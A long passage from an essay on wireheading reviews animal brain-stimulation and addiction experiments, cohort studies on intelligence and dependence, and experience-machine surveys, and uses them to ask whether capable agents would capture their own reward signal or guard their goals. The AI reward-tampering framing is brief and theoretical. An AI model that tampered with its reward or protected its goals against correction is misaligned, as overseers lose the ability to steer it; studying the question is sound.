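Some rats chose stimulation over food. In an account by Olds that Thompson reprints, a rat that had gone 24 hours without food entered a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. It received current halfway down the right arm and always stopped there without going on to the food. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janice Lindy gave rats only one hour a day to press one lever for food and another for stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved.

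Weaker stimulation doesn't have this effect. McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017), in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making than Food Reward*, let rats choose between sugar pellets and stimulation at various frequencies. The rats either preferred the sugar or had no clear preference. But food has the disadvantage that animals get full. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) found that mice pressing a lever to stimulate their dopamine neurons didn't slow down as mice do when they work for food. (Dopamine is a chemical messenger that helps the brain learn from rewards and pursue them.)

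### Patients with electrodes

The psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients at Tulane University and let some of them control the current. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two of these patients and concludes that people will stimulate some parts of the brain at high rates for reasons other than pleasure. One patient most often pressed a button that made him irritable. It also made him feel he was about to recall a memory, and he kept pressing to try to bring it into focus.

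Another of Heath's patients would press a lever up to 2,000 times at a steady rate until someone told him to stop. After he had gone seven hours without food, the experimenters brought in an attractive tray of food. He glanced at it repeatedly but kept pressing, and later said he knew he could have stopped to eat. This resembles the rat in the T-maze, except that he also kept pressing at the same rate after the experimenters had switched off the current. When they told him to stop, he ate heartily. He may have been following what he took to be his instructions, so his pressing is poor evidence that the stimulation was irresistible.

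Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues report much stronger evidence in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986). A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain, which also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the details. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and frequently tampered with the device to make the current stronger. She sometimes begged for help limiting her access, but each time she soon demanded the device back.

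This is close to a human case of wireheading, and Portenoy and his co-authors concluded that addiction to deep brain stimulation is possible. A single case can't show how common such addiction is, because doctors publish the cases that surprise them. Few patients have had both an electrode in a rewarding part of the brain and free control of the current.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that pressing a button doesn't measure pleasure. If it did, the patient who was trying to recall a memory would be hard to explain. They distinguish wanting, which makes an animal pursue something, from liking, the pleasure it gets from having it. They measure wanting by the effort an animal makes and liking by its facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do.

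In a 1998 review, Berridge and Robinson described rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains. These rats would starve beside food unless someone fed them, but they still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues. Conversely, electrically stimulating the hypothalamus can make a rat eat greedily without showing more signs of liking the taste. On this evidence, dopamine contributes much more to wanting than to liking. In 1993, Robinson and Berridge had proposed that repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive, so that people increasingly crave a drug without enjoying it more.

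Lever-press counts therefore measure how strongly stimulation drives pursuit, but not whether the rat enjoys it. A learner that has captured its pleasure has something it might sensibly have chosen, and it may stop when it has had enough, whereas one that has captured the signal that drives pursuit may keep going back even when the results are miserable. Portenoy's patient did feel pleasure, but in the last two years of her compulsive use she also had frequent attacks of anxiety and periods of almost complete inactivity. Someone who imagined only the pleasure before using such a device would have misjudged it.

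### Paying for stimulation with pain

Dependence means continuing despite harm, so a rat that presses a lever all day doesn't meet the definition if pressing does it no harm. *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* (Nature News, 2018) describes a 2018 experiment that comes closer, by Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues at the University of Geneva. The researchers genetically altered mice so that laser light would activate their dopamine neurons, and gave them a lever that switched on the laser. The mice pressed it avidly for 40 minutes a day over almost two weeks.

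The experimenters then paired one in three rewards with a brief electric shock to the feet. About 40% of the 109 mice greatly reduced their pressing, and the other 60% kept pressing. Both groups had stimulated themselves about equally before the shocks began, so earlier use didn't explain the difference. When the experimenters retested 26 mice over two months, individuals behaved much as they had the first time.

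The mice that carried on had stronger connections between the orbitofrontal cortex, which is involved in decisions, and the dorsal striatum, which helps to start actions. Weakening these connections made persistent mice give up, and strengthening them made the others persist, for at least six days in each case. In *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, Lüscher and his co-authors discuss two interpretations. The laser experiments suggest that decision-making areas gain influence over behaviour, which fits an animal actively pursuing a goal, but much of the evidence on drugs suggests that these areas lose control to habit. The difference matters because better planning would help an animal pursuing stimulation to get more of it, whereas a habit can run without planning.

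Cocaine held fewer mice than the laser did. Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, trained 35 mice to give themselves cocaine through a tube into a vein, then added a slightly weaker shock to every third dose. Only 8 mice, or 23%, persisted. Two experiments with rats gave similar figures:

- *Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits* classed 18% of its rats as highly compulsive.
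- *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories*, a review, describes an experiment in which 20% of rats kept seeking cocaine despite shocks after a long history of use. None did so after a short history.

Researchers often compare these figures with the proportion of people who try cocaine and become dependent, which is also about one in five. The match is suggestive, but the animal figure could easily have been different, because it depends on the strength of the shock, the length of training and the cutoff the experimenters use to separate the groups.

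### When something else is on offer

The animals in these tests could take the stimulation or drug or go without. In *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026) offered mice a drop of tasty fat solution as an alternative. The mice weren't short of food, and they tried both rewards many times before choosing between them.

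| Alternative to the fat | Number of mice | Preferred fat | No clear preference | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief laser stimulation | 68 | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| Stimulation with 15 times as many bursts | 27 | 22% | 0% | 78% |
| The longer stimulation, with a risk of shock | 27 | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Low dose of cocaine | 25 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| High dose of cocaine | 49 | 45% | 0% | 55% |

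The strength of the signal affects whether mice prefer stimulation to fat. Of the 27 mice offered longer stimulation, 7 had preferred the brief version to fat, and 21 preferred the longer one. In the shock experiment, all the mice had preferred stimulation before the shocks began, but two thirds switched to fat once there was a risk of shock.

The same work tested a theory about why artificial rewards might take over. Cheese stops producing a prediction error once a mouse expects it, but a laser or a dose of cocaine raises dopamine however well the mouse predicts it. If each burst acted as a new prediction error of 1, and the mouse raised the value of the cue by a tenth of the error each time, 500 trials would add 50 to that value, and it would keep rising. Pascoli and colleagues gave 29 mice more than 500 further trials of brief stimulation over four weeks. The dopamine response to the cue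 didn't grow, and the mice didn't shift towards stimulation. A few that had been undecided moved slightly towards the fat. Repeatedly triggering the learning signal was therefore not enough to make the mice's attachment to stimulation keep growing.

Rats can be much less interested in cocaine than these mice were. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats eight choices a day between a dose of cocaine and 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Each day, the rats sampled both options twice before choosing, so that they knew what they were choosing between. In all, 94% preferred the sweet water. Rats preferred cocaine to plain water, so thirst alone doesn't explain the result.

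To try to reverse the result, the experimenters raised the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the level that causes convulsions, delayed the sweet water by up to 18 seconds, and raised the number of presses required for either reward from two to eight. The rats still preferred the sweet water. Eleven other rats had first had cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks, and their daily intake had risen from about 7 to 26 milligrams. None preferred cocaine when given the choice. The higher figure for mice may reflect the species, the doses or the appeal of fat compared with saccharin, so neither result should be treated as a fixed rate of capture.

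In 2018, Marco Venniro and colleagues reported that rats with a history of drug use would choose company over a drug, pressing a lever that opened a door to another rat instead of one that delivered the drug. *What does a dollar mean to you?* describes later work by the same group in which rats always chose company over cocaine unless the experimenters considerably delayed the company or punished the rats for choosing it. The review *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors* reports that rewarding company protects even rats with extensive drug experience, while isolation or defeat by another rat generally increases later drug use. But *Social Contact Reinforces Cocaine Self-Administration in Young Adult Male Rats* found that contact with another rat can encourage cocaine use when the contact and the cocaine come together.

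The best-known experiment of this kind is Rat Park. Around 1980, Bruce Alexander and colleagues in Canada housed some rats together in a large enclosure and others alone in small cages, and offered both groups a sweetened morphine solution. The rats in the enclosure drank much less of it. Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. One by Petrie in 1996 did not find that the enclosure reduced drinking, possibly because the rats came from a different strain. Rat Park is therefore weaker evidence than the direct choice experiments, in which each animal samples both rewards and picks one.

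Alternatives also affect whether people take drugs. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* describes a treatment in which people addicted to cocaine could earn money by staying off the drug. They stayed abstinent for longer than people in a 12-step programme. The treatment also included education about drugs, so the money may not explain the whole difference.

### How many drug users become dependent

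In national surveys, a sample of the population report which drugs they have used and whether they have ever had symptoms of dependence. *Epidemiologic Analysis of Alcohol and Tobacco Use* gives figures from the US National Comorbidity Survey of the early 1990s, which covered people aged 15 to 54. James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler published the survey's figures for other drugs in 1994. In 2011, Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a survey from the early 2000s to estimate how many users would ever become dependent.

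| Drug | Users already dependent at some point, early 1990s | Users expected to become dependent in their lifetime, early 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | No estimate |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

The figures in the second column are generally higher, partly because they allow for people who haven't yet had time to become dependent. *Challenging the "Inoffensiveness" of Regular Cannabis Use* cites higher estimates for cannabis, from research in Australia, New Zealand and the United States in which one in six or seven users became dependent. Household surveys also miss people who are in prison, homeless or dead, which probably matters most for heroin. Both US surveys were done before illicit fentanyl and very strong cannabis became common, so rates could be higher now.

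Most drug users avoid dependence, but tobacco is the clear exception. It produces a much milder experience than heroin or cocaine, so the intensity of a drug's pleasure doesn't predict how many users will become dependent. Cigarettes are also cheap and legal, and a smoker can take hundreds of small doses a day. Dependence without intense pleasure fits the distinction between wanting and liking, but doesn't prove it.

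### Soldiers who came home from Vietnam

Many American soldiers in Vietnam could easily get cheap, strong heroin. *Beyond America's War on Drugs* reports that the sociologist Lee Robins interviewed men who had returned in 1971 and found that 45% had used opium or heroin there. About a fifth of all the men had been addicted. Officials feared a wave of addiction at home, but only 5% of those addicted in Vietnam were still addicted in their first year back, according to the figures in *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers*.

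Only about 12% of the men who had been addicted became addicted again at any time in the first three years after their return. They hadn't simply lost access to the drug, since nearly half of them used narcotics again. The men had returned to families, jobs and places they didn't associate with heroin, and they no longer faced the boredom and danger of the war. They had also had to test clean before flying home, and many had smoked heroin rather than injecting it.

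People who seek treatment for heroin dependence usually recover much more slowly. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health Among People with Heroin Dependence* followed an Australian group, nearly all of whom were using heroin at the start. The proportion who had used it in the past month fell over the first 11 years, then stayed about the same, and was still 24% after 18 to 20 years. This group is biased towards severe cases, because people who stop without help never enter such a study. It shows how long dependence can last in those cases, but the veterans are more typical of ordinary people who suddenly have access to a drug for a limited time.

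### How common capture is

Almost any rat or mouse will use a lever that stimulates the right part of its brain. If capture means continuing despite serious harm, direct stimulation captured roughly half of the Geneva mice, counting a later experiment in which 52 of 124 persisted, and cocaine captured about a fifth of the rodents that took it. In people, between about a tenth and a third of users become dependent for most drugs, according to the surveys, and the share is higher for tobacco.

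These human figures leave out everyone who could have tried a drug and didn't. If everyone in a population could get cocaine, 15% tried it, and 20% of those became dependent, only 3% of the people with access would be dependent. We can't get a comparable figure for direct stimulation from the few patients with electrodes, but the mouse experiments suggest it would be higher than the figure for drugs, at least where the signal is strong and there is little else to do.

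## Whether intelligence protects people from addiction

Intelligence could affect how likely people are to try a drug and how likely those who try it are to become dependent, and it could raise one while lowering the other. The most useful evidence comes from cohort studies, which follow the same people for years. If researchers measure intelligence early and drug use much later, the drugs are unlikely to have caused the differences in intelligence.

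### Bright children and later drug use

White and Batty's *Intelligence across childhood in relation to illegal drug use in adulthood* compared the IQ scores of almost 8,000 people born in Britain in 1970, measured at ages 5 and 10 for the 1970 British Cohort Study, with their later drug use. The children with higher scores were more likely to use illegal drugs as adults. Compared with women who had scored in the bottom third at age 5, women who had scored in the top third had 2.25 times the odds of using cannabis at 30 and 2.35 times the odds of using cocaine. If 10% of the bottom third used cannabis, an odds ratio of 2.25 would mean that 20% of the top third did. Among men, the odds were 1.46 times as high for amphetamines, 1.65 times for ecstasy and 1.57 times for taking more than three different drugs.

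Neither distress in adolescence nor social and economic position explained these links. Curiosity might explain them, since it could lead a child both to do well on tests and to try drugs. Going to university might also contribute. *How Competent are Adolescent Bullying Perpetrators and Victims*, which used two groups of young people in the Netherlands, found that more intelligent adolescents were more likely to drink as young adults. It suggested, but did not test, that this was because they were more likely to become students, who tend to drink. The British figures leave out about a third of the eligible cohort members. If heavy users with low scores were the hardest to keep in touch with, the real difference would be smaller.

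These results are about use, not dependence. White (2022) reports in *Associations between illicit drug use in early adulthood and mortality* that, at about age 30, 19% of the same cohort had taken an illegal drug in the past year, far more than could plausibly have been dependent.

The cohort also has data on problem drinking, a measure closer to addiction. *Childhood mental ability and adult alcohol intake and alcohol problems* (Batty, Deary and colleagues, 2008) reports that, among 8,170 members, those with higher scores at age 10 drank more, and more often, at 30. After adjustment for other factors, each extra standard deviation of ability (15 IQ points) was associated with 38% higher odds of problem drinking in women and 17% higher odds in men. Batty and colleagues called the results unexpected.

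*Childhood cognitive ability and adult mental health* (Hatch, Jones and colleagues, 2007) reports a similar result in an older British cohort. Among 1,875 people born in 1946, those with higher childhood ability were more likely to show signs of alcohol abuse at 53, even after adjustment for education and social position. The study measured these signs with the CAGE questionnaire, whose four questions include whether people have felt guilty about their drinking or thought they should cut down. People who reflect more on their habits may say yes more readily, so a higher score needn't mean more dependence. Still, nothing in the British results suggests that intelligence protects people from trying drugs or from drinking too much.

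### Diagnoses among Swedish conscripts

The results are very different for disorders serious enough to appear in medical records. Sweden used to test the intelligence of nearly all young men at about 18, when it assessed them for military service. *Measures of General Intelligence and Risk for Alcohol Use Disorder* (Capusan, Davis and colleagues, 2025) matched the scores of 573,855 men born between 1950 and 1962 with records of their later diagnoses and deaths. None of the men had a recorded substance use disorder when they took the test.

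| IQ group | Number of men | Later had alcohol use disorder | Adjusted risk compared with the medium group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (about 85 or less) | 119,217 | 10.0% | 1.43 times |
| Medium | 303,778 | 6.4% | – |
| High (about 115 or more) | 150,860 | 4.0% | 0.60 times |

The last column adjusts for birth year, crowding in the childhood home, substance use disorder in a parent, and the man's own depression, anxiety or ADHD. The result barely changed when the count started five years later, to allow for men whose drinking problem might already have lowered their score at 18. The risk fell steeply as IQ rose at the lower end of the scale, then levelled off.

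These records mostly capture severe cases, because they come from specialist care and death certificates. They may also exaggerate the benefit of intelligence. Men with high scores are more likely to have money and a tolerant employer, and so might drink heavily for years without a diagnosis. In other analyses of Swedish conscripts, the link between intelligence and alcohol-related hospital admission nearly disappears after adjustment for the men's social position as adults. That adjustment is hard to interpret, because intelligence may protect men by helping them get good jobs, but drinking can also make them lose those jobs.

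### Why use and disorder can point in opposite directions

Simple arithmetic shows how more intelligent people could be keener to try a drug and yet less likely to become dependent on it. With some invented figures:

| Group | Try the drug | Users who become dependent | Whole group that becomes dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ability | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Higher ability | 20% | 10% | 2% |

A survey of use would find twice as many users in the second group, while hospital records would show a third fewer cases.

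Some Norwegian evidence fits this pattern. Degerud, Ystrøm and colleagues (2017), in *The interplay between cognitive ability, alcohol consumption, and health characteristics*, linked the conscription test results of 63,120 men to health surveys in middle age. Men of low ability drank three times a month on average, and men of high ability nearly five times. But frequent drinking was associated with worse health in the low-ability group. For every ten extra drinking occasions a month, the share of men with mental distress was about 4 percentage points higher in the low-ability group and 1 point higher in the high-ability group. Causation could run either way, since distress can also lead people to drink.

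Rogne, Pedersen and Von Soest (2020), in *Intelligence, alcohol consumption, and adverse consequences*, studied a younger and much smaller group of about 1,100 Norwegian men. At 28, men with higher intelligence scores drank slightly more often, by about 0.3 occasions a month for each point on a nine-point scale. They didn't get drunk more often, and they scored about the same as other men on a standard questionnaire about harmful drinking. Unlike Degerud and colleagues, Rogne and colleagues found no sign that intelligence weakened the link between drinking often and being harmed by it.

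The difference between use and disorder can't be the whole explanation, because British and Swedish findings on use also conflict. *IQ and level of alcohol consumption* (Sjölund, Hemmingsson and Allebeck, 2015) found that, before adjustment, Swedish conscripts' odds of binge drinking rose by 9% with each step down the nine-point intelligence scale, so the lowest-scoring men had about twice the odds of the highest-scoring. Adjustment weakened the link.

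Rogne and colleagues suggest that drinking culture matters. When the Swedish men started drinking, around 1970, people in Sweden and Norway drank little during the week and binged at weekends, often on spirits. By the 1990s, Norwegians were drinking more wine, often with meals. Degerud and colleagues studied men of the same generation as the Swedish conscripts, but these men described their drinking in middle age, mostly in the 1990s. The more able men drank over twice as much wine as the least able but less spirits, though in a smaller sample they also binged more. Intelligence may therefore influence which social habits people pick up, as well as how well they control them.

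The Swedish diagnoses are evidence against Herd's expectation that better planners will pursue reward more strictly. The British results may seem to fit it, but they are a weaker test of capture, because people who drink wine with dinner or take ecstasy a few times a year aren't giving up much else for alcohol or drugs.

### Brothers and genes

Intelligent people tend to have richer parents, better health and more schooling, any of which could protect them from addiction. Comparing brothers removes much of these differences, because brothers grow up in the same family and share many of their genes. The Swedish cohort included 191,928 men with at least one brother in the data. Capusan and colleagues found that a man in the low-IQ group had 1.37 times the risk of a brother in the medium-IQ group. The ratio in the full cohort was only slightly higher, at 1.43, so family background explains little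 of the low-IQ group's extra risk.

At the high end, the brothers did not differ significantly. Some of the apparent benefit of high intelligence may therefore come from high scorers' families. A smaller benefit could still exist, because comparisons between brothers include fewer men and are less precise. Brothers can also differ in ways other than intelligence, such as childhood illness.

Capusan and colleagues also used Mendelian randomisation. People get their genetic variants at conception, so schooling and income cannot affect which variants they have. If variants linked to lower scores on cognitive tests are also linked to more alcohol use disorder, lower ability may be a cause of the disorder. Capusan and colleagues found such an effect on alcohol use disorder but no significant effect on how much people drank, which supports the idea that intelligence affects control over drinking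 more than the amount people drink. The main weakness of the method is that a variant may affect test scores and addiction by separate routes. They found signs of this and reported estimates that correct for the variants that fit worst.

Adjusting for education gave different results in different countries. In data mostly from the United States and Britain, the effect of cognitive ability disappeared once the analysis adjusted for genetic differences related to education. In Finnish data, the same adjustment made the effect larger. Among the Swedish conscripts, education accounted for only about 14% of the effect. Capusan and colleagues think education plays a different role in the Nordic countries because schooling and health care are shared more equally there.

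Agents that value outcomes in the world are supposed to resist wireheading because they foresee what they would lose. Foresight may protect people from addiction too, but education can also protect them by giving them a career and other things they would rather do than drink. The rats that gave up cocaine for sweet water didn't need foresight, only a better option that they had already tried. An intelligent person with good prospects may avoid addiction for either reason, and the cohort studies can't show which.

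### Waiting for a larger reward

A more direct test of foresight is whether people will wait for a larger reward. Psychologists offer people choices such as £50 now or £100 in six months, and often describe the results with the formula

$$V=\frac{A}{1+kD},$$

where $A$ is the size of the reward, $D$ is the delay, $V$ is what the delayed reward is worth to the person now, and $k$ measures impatience. The formula applies to later harms as well. Suppose a drug brings a pleasure worth 10 points today and a harm worth 50 points in a year. With $k=0.005$ per day, the harm counts for about 18 points today, so the person refuses. With $k=0.02$, it counts for only 6, and the person takes the drug.

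A 2008 meta-analysis by Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray found that more intelligent people tended to be more willing to wait. According to the 2021 review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, later large studies found correlations of similar size, between about 0.17 and 0.31. The link seems to hold from childhood to adulthood, and intelligence and patience may depend on some of the same brain areas. But correlations of this size mean that intelligence accounts for only about 3% to 10% of the variation in patience.

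Patience can explain only a small part of any protection intelligence gives against addiction. If intelligence correlates at 0.25 with patience, and patience correlates at 0.3 with avoiding dependence, the path through patience would produce a correlation of only 0.075 between intelligence and avoiding dependence. Patience also gives people a reason to refuse a drug only if they expect it to harm them, so it wouldn't deter someone who thinks, perhaps rightly, that occasional use is safe.

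The tests are imperfect. Refusing to wait a year for an extra pound isn't short-sighted if a bank would pay more, so *Four converging measures of temporal discounting* (Basile and Toplak, 2015) scored 99 university students only on choices where waiting paid better than simple interest. But even a well-designed score measures how someone chooses about money when calm, and it may be a poor guide to what the same person would do while craving a drug.

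### Anaesthetists

Trainee anaesthetists have passed years of difficult exams, know what opioids do, and handle very strong ones every day. *Substance Use Disorder Among Anesthesiology Residents, 1975–2009* (Warner, Berge and colleagues, 2013) used training, licensing and death records to study 44,612 of these doctors in American programmes. It found that 384 of them (0.86%) had a substance use disorder during training, a rate of 2.16 cases per 1,000 doctors per year of training.

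The records named the substance in 242 cases. Of these doctors, 57% had injected opioids, usually fentanyl, and 35% had misused alcohol. Only 15% of the 384 had a recorded history of substance problems before training. Among those whose date of first use was known, half began more than two years into the programme. Twenty-eight of the 384 died during training, all because of their drug use. Of the doctors whom the programmes detected and who survived, an estimated 43% would relapse within 30 years, despite their expert knowledge and the risk to their careers.

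The rate of 0.86% is a minimum, because many cases never reach the records. It can't be compared with the one-in-five rate of dependence among cocaine users, because nobody knows how many of these doctors ever tried the drugs they handled. A follow-up by the same group, *Substance Use Disorder in Physicians* (2020), estimated that 1.6% of anaesthetists with no recorded disorder in training would develop one over the next 30 years. That estimate includes only cases that ended in death or a report to the certifying board.

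Other doctors make a better comparison than the general public, because they have similar ability and training but less access to anaesthetic drugs. The follow-up cites an analysis of deaths between 1979 and 1995, in which anaesthetists were almost three times as likely to die from drug-related causes as internists (specialists in general adult medicine). The gap was much smaller for alcohol, which is equally available to all doctors. In a national survey, about 18% of anaesthetists screened positive for alcohol abuse or dependence, compared with 15% of all doctors. This suggests access accounts for many of the extra drug deaths, although the specialty might also attract people already interested in drugs.

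*Substance Misuse Among Medical Students, Resident Physicians, and Fellow Physicians* reviews research that began in the 1990s. That research found that American medical students and doctors used less tobacco, cannabis and cocaine than the general population, but at least as much alcohol and benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives that doctors can prescribe. High ability and medical knowledge may put people off some drugs, but they don't prevent all drug use.

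### How large the protection could be

The Swedish figures give a rough upper limit on how much intelligence protects men from alcohol use disorder. If intelligence caused the whole difference between the groups, moving men from the low group to the high one would cut their risk of a diagnosis from 10% to 4%, preventing 6 cases in every 100 men. The comparison between brothers implies a smaller effect. If the low group had 1.37 times the medium group's risk of 6.4%, its risk would be about 8.8%, so moving men from low to medium would prevent two or three cases in every 100. Moving them from medium to high might prevent few more, or none.

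Genetic evidence also suggests a moderate effect. Capusan and colleagues found that, among 5,424 Americans, the 10% with the highest genetic scores for cognitive performance had 35% lower odds of alcohol use disorder than the 10% with the lowest. These scores capture only part of the differences in ability, so the effect of ability itself could be larger. But the British evidence gives no reason to expect intelligence to protect people from trying illegal drugs.

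These comparisons cover a narrow range of ability. IQ ranks people against each other, and a 30-point gap that matters a great deal at school is small next to the difference between a person and a rat. Almost everyone in the Swedish cohort could understand that alcohol is addictive, and none of them could remove a craving by rewriting his own brain. The levelling-off at high scores could mean that foresight stops helping once people understand the danger, or that the remaining cases have causes, such as grief or inherited vulnerability, that a somewhat higher IQ can't do much about. An agent far more capable than any person might remove those causes or find rewards much stronger than alcohol, so extending the Swedish curve beyond the human range would be a guess.

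## How people choose when they could change their own desires

Dependence usually builds up over many small decisions, so it is weak evidence of what people would do if someone offered them captured reward all at once. The philosopher Robert Nozick posed that choice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the experience machine that Herd discusses. Its users would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend.

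### The experience machine

Nozick's first version offered the machine for two years at a time. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, his 1989 version offered it for life and stipulated that users would forget having entered. Other people could have machines too, so nobody had to stay out to look after others. Nozick expected most people to refuse. He took this as evidence against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. Hedonists can reply that people are mistaken about what is good for them. For wireheading, though, whether people care about things beyond their own experience matters more than whether they should.

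Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse because they don't want to give up the life they have. In an experiment published in 2010, he asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in a machine and could now leave it. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results:

| What the students heard about their real life | Would leave the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
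| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

Students who cared only about reality would all have left the machine, even for prison, and most of those who cared only about pleasure should have left for Monaco. De Brigard concluded that the students were attached to the status quo. But each group had only 24 students, so the gap between 54% and 50% is one student. The students also had a better reason to stay than habit, because leaving would have meant losing everyone they had ever known.

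Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked 79 first-year students Nozick's original question, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. If status quo bias were equally strong in both directions, the true preference for reality would be midway between this figure and De Brigard's 54%, at about 69%. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different students and wording. About a third of those who refused the machine also gave reasons that the scenario had ruled out, such as the machine breaking down.

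Weijers then wrote a scenario meant to remove these distortions. A stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences, and half in reality. He must now choose one or the other for good. About 55% of students said the machine would be best for him. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), a set of slides for a later talk, breaks down the shift of about 40 percentage points from Nozick's scenario to this one. Of these, 16 points came from rewriting the offer to remove distractions, 12 from choosing for a stranger, and 12 from splitting Boris's past between the two lives. So the status quo matters, but it doesn't explain most of the shift.

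Boris would also be much happier in the machine, so someone could value reality and still think he should enter. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life. Of 81 people surveyed online, 73 chose reality for him. The survey didn't let them answer that the two lives were equally good, which weakens the result, but only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Most people seem to value reality for its own sake, but many would give it up for enough extra pleasure.

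People also value their family and friends. In Weijers's 2018 survey, 42% of 140 Americans said they should accept a permanent place in an experience machine. Among 101 others, who read that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines, 68% said they should accept.

Researchers generally told people in these surveys to ignore the effects on their families, because philosophers wanted to know what makes a life good for the person living it. Some people couldn't. One philosopher in a study by Guido Löhr said they could not ignore their husband and son. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such answers as failures to follow the rules of the thought experiment. But they are among the most useful evidence about wireheading, because a person who refuses the machine for the sake of a child is judging it by how using it would affect the world.

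Löhr found that philosophers, who are trained in this sort of reasoning, were only slightly more consistent than other people across versions of the experience machine story. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* notes that some people who reject the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it.

When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill in 2018, the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. A pill is more familiar than a tank, but it also lets people go on seeing the real world and living among real people while it changes how they feel. Taking it is therefore closer to editing a reward signal than entering the machine is.

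### The monk

A commenter on Cohen's essay about reward tampering gave the example of a monk who predicts that a narcotic would feel more rewarding than any meditation he has experienced. The monk declines it because he also predicts that it would shift his goals towards the drug and away from things he cares about now, such as seeing other people smile. Responding to a related example, in which someone chases high scores out of a love of video games, Cohen said that his argument applies to anyone who pursues reward, whatever the deeper motive. That is fair, but the argument doesn't cover the monk, because he isn't pursuing reward.

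As the commenter tells it, the monk is preserving his goals, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the murder pill. But he would behave in the same way if he feared an overdose, or if he thought the drug would make him miserable in the long run. Changing the offer would separate these motives:

| Offer | If he fears side effects | If he wants lasting happiness | If he is preserving his goals |
|---|---|---|---|
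| A harmless drug that makes him happy for life but changes his aims | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| A harmless drug that gives him a pleasant hour and leaves his aims alone | Accepts | Accepts | Has no reason to refuse |

Real drugs bring health risks, legal trouble and changed priorities together, so an ordinary refusal doesn't show which of these mattered. The pill experiment comes closer to separating them. The rise in acceptance would fit the idea that people mind losing what they aim at more than they mind artificial pleasure, but it could also mean that they find pills less frightening. The monk's example shows that a person can coherently understand a reward and turn it down, but not how many people refuse for his reason.

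### Willing and unwilling addicts

The monk's judgement about which desires to have also controls what he does. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt considered people for whom this isn't true. He distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, such as a drug, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. He was most interested in what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move them to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving, to understand it better, without wanting to act on it. This is a second-order desire but not a second-order volition.

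Frankfurt described three addicts with equally strong cravings:

- The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain. He wants the desire to abstain to win, but the craving defeats it.
- The willing addict is content with his craving. If it began to fade, he would try to renew it.
- The "wanton" has no view about which of his desires should win.

All three take the drug, so their behaviour alone doesn't show whether they approve of it. When somebody offers them a cure, however, the unwilling addict has a reason to accept, the willing addict has a reason to refuse, and the wanton will follow whichever desire is strongest. Portenoy's patient, who begged for help and then demanded her device back, moved between these positions.

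The argument that intelligent agents will protect their goals assumes that an agent's evaluation of a plan decides its actions. But an unwilling addict can evaluate the drug correctly and take it anyway. Dayan (2021), in *When will's wont wants wanting*, analyses such conflicts in terms of reinforcement learning, including the differences between wanting and liking and between model-free and model-based control. If habit or craving can overrule planning, better planning helps an agent recognise its mistake but not avoid it, unless the agent can find a way to change the craving.

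The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, and asked why it should have any special authority. The objection is especially strong for the willing addict, because the drug may have produced his approval as well as his craving. Asking people whether they endorse their desires is therefore most informative before a drug, or anything similar, has changed what they endorse.

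### Choosing dependence with foresight

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) that a person might foresee dependence accurately and still choose it. In their theory, accumulated past use makes the drug more attractive and, if the addiction is harmful, makes the rest of life worse. The person weighs all the future effects and picks the plan with the highest total value.

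A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let $c$ be 1 in a year when someone uses the drug and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be the stock of past use, half of which wears off each year:

$$U_t=c_t\,(6+2S_t)-6S_t,\qquad S_{t+1}=\tfrac{1}{2}S_t+c_t.$$

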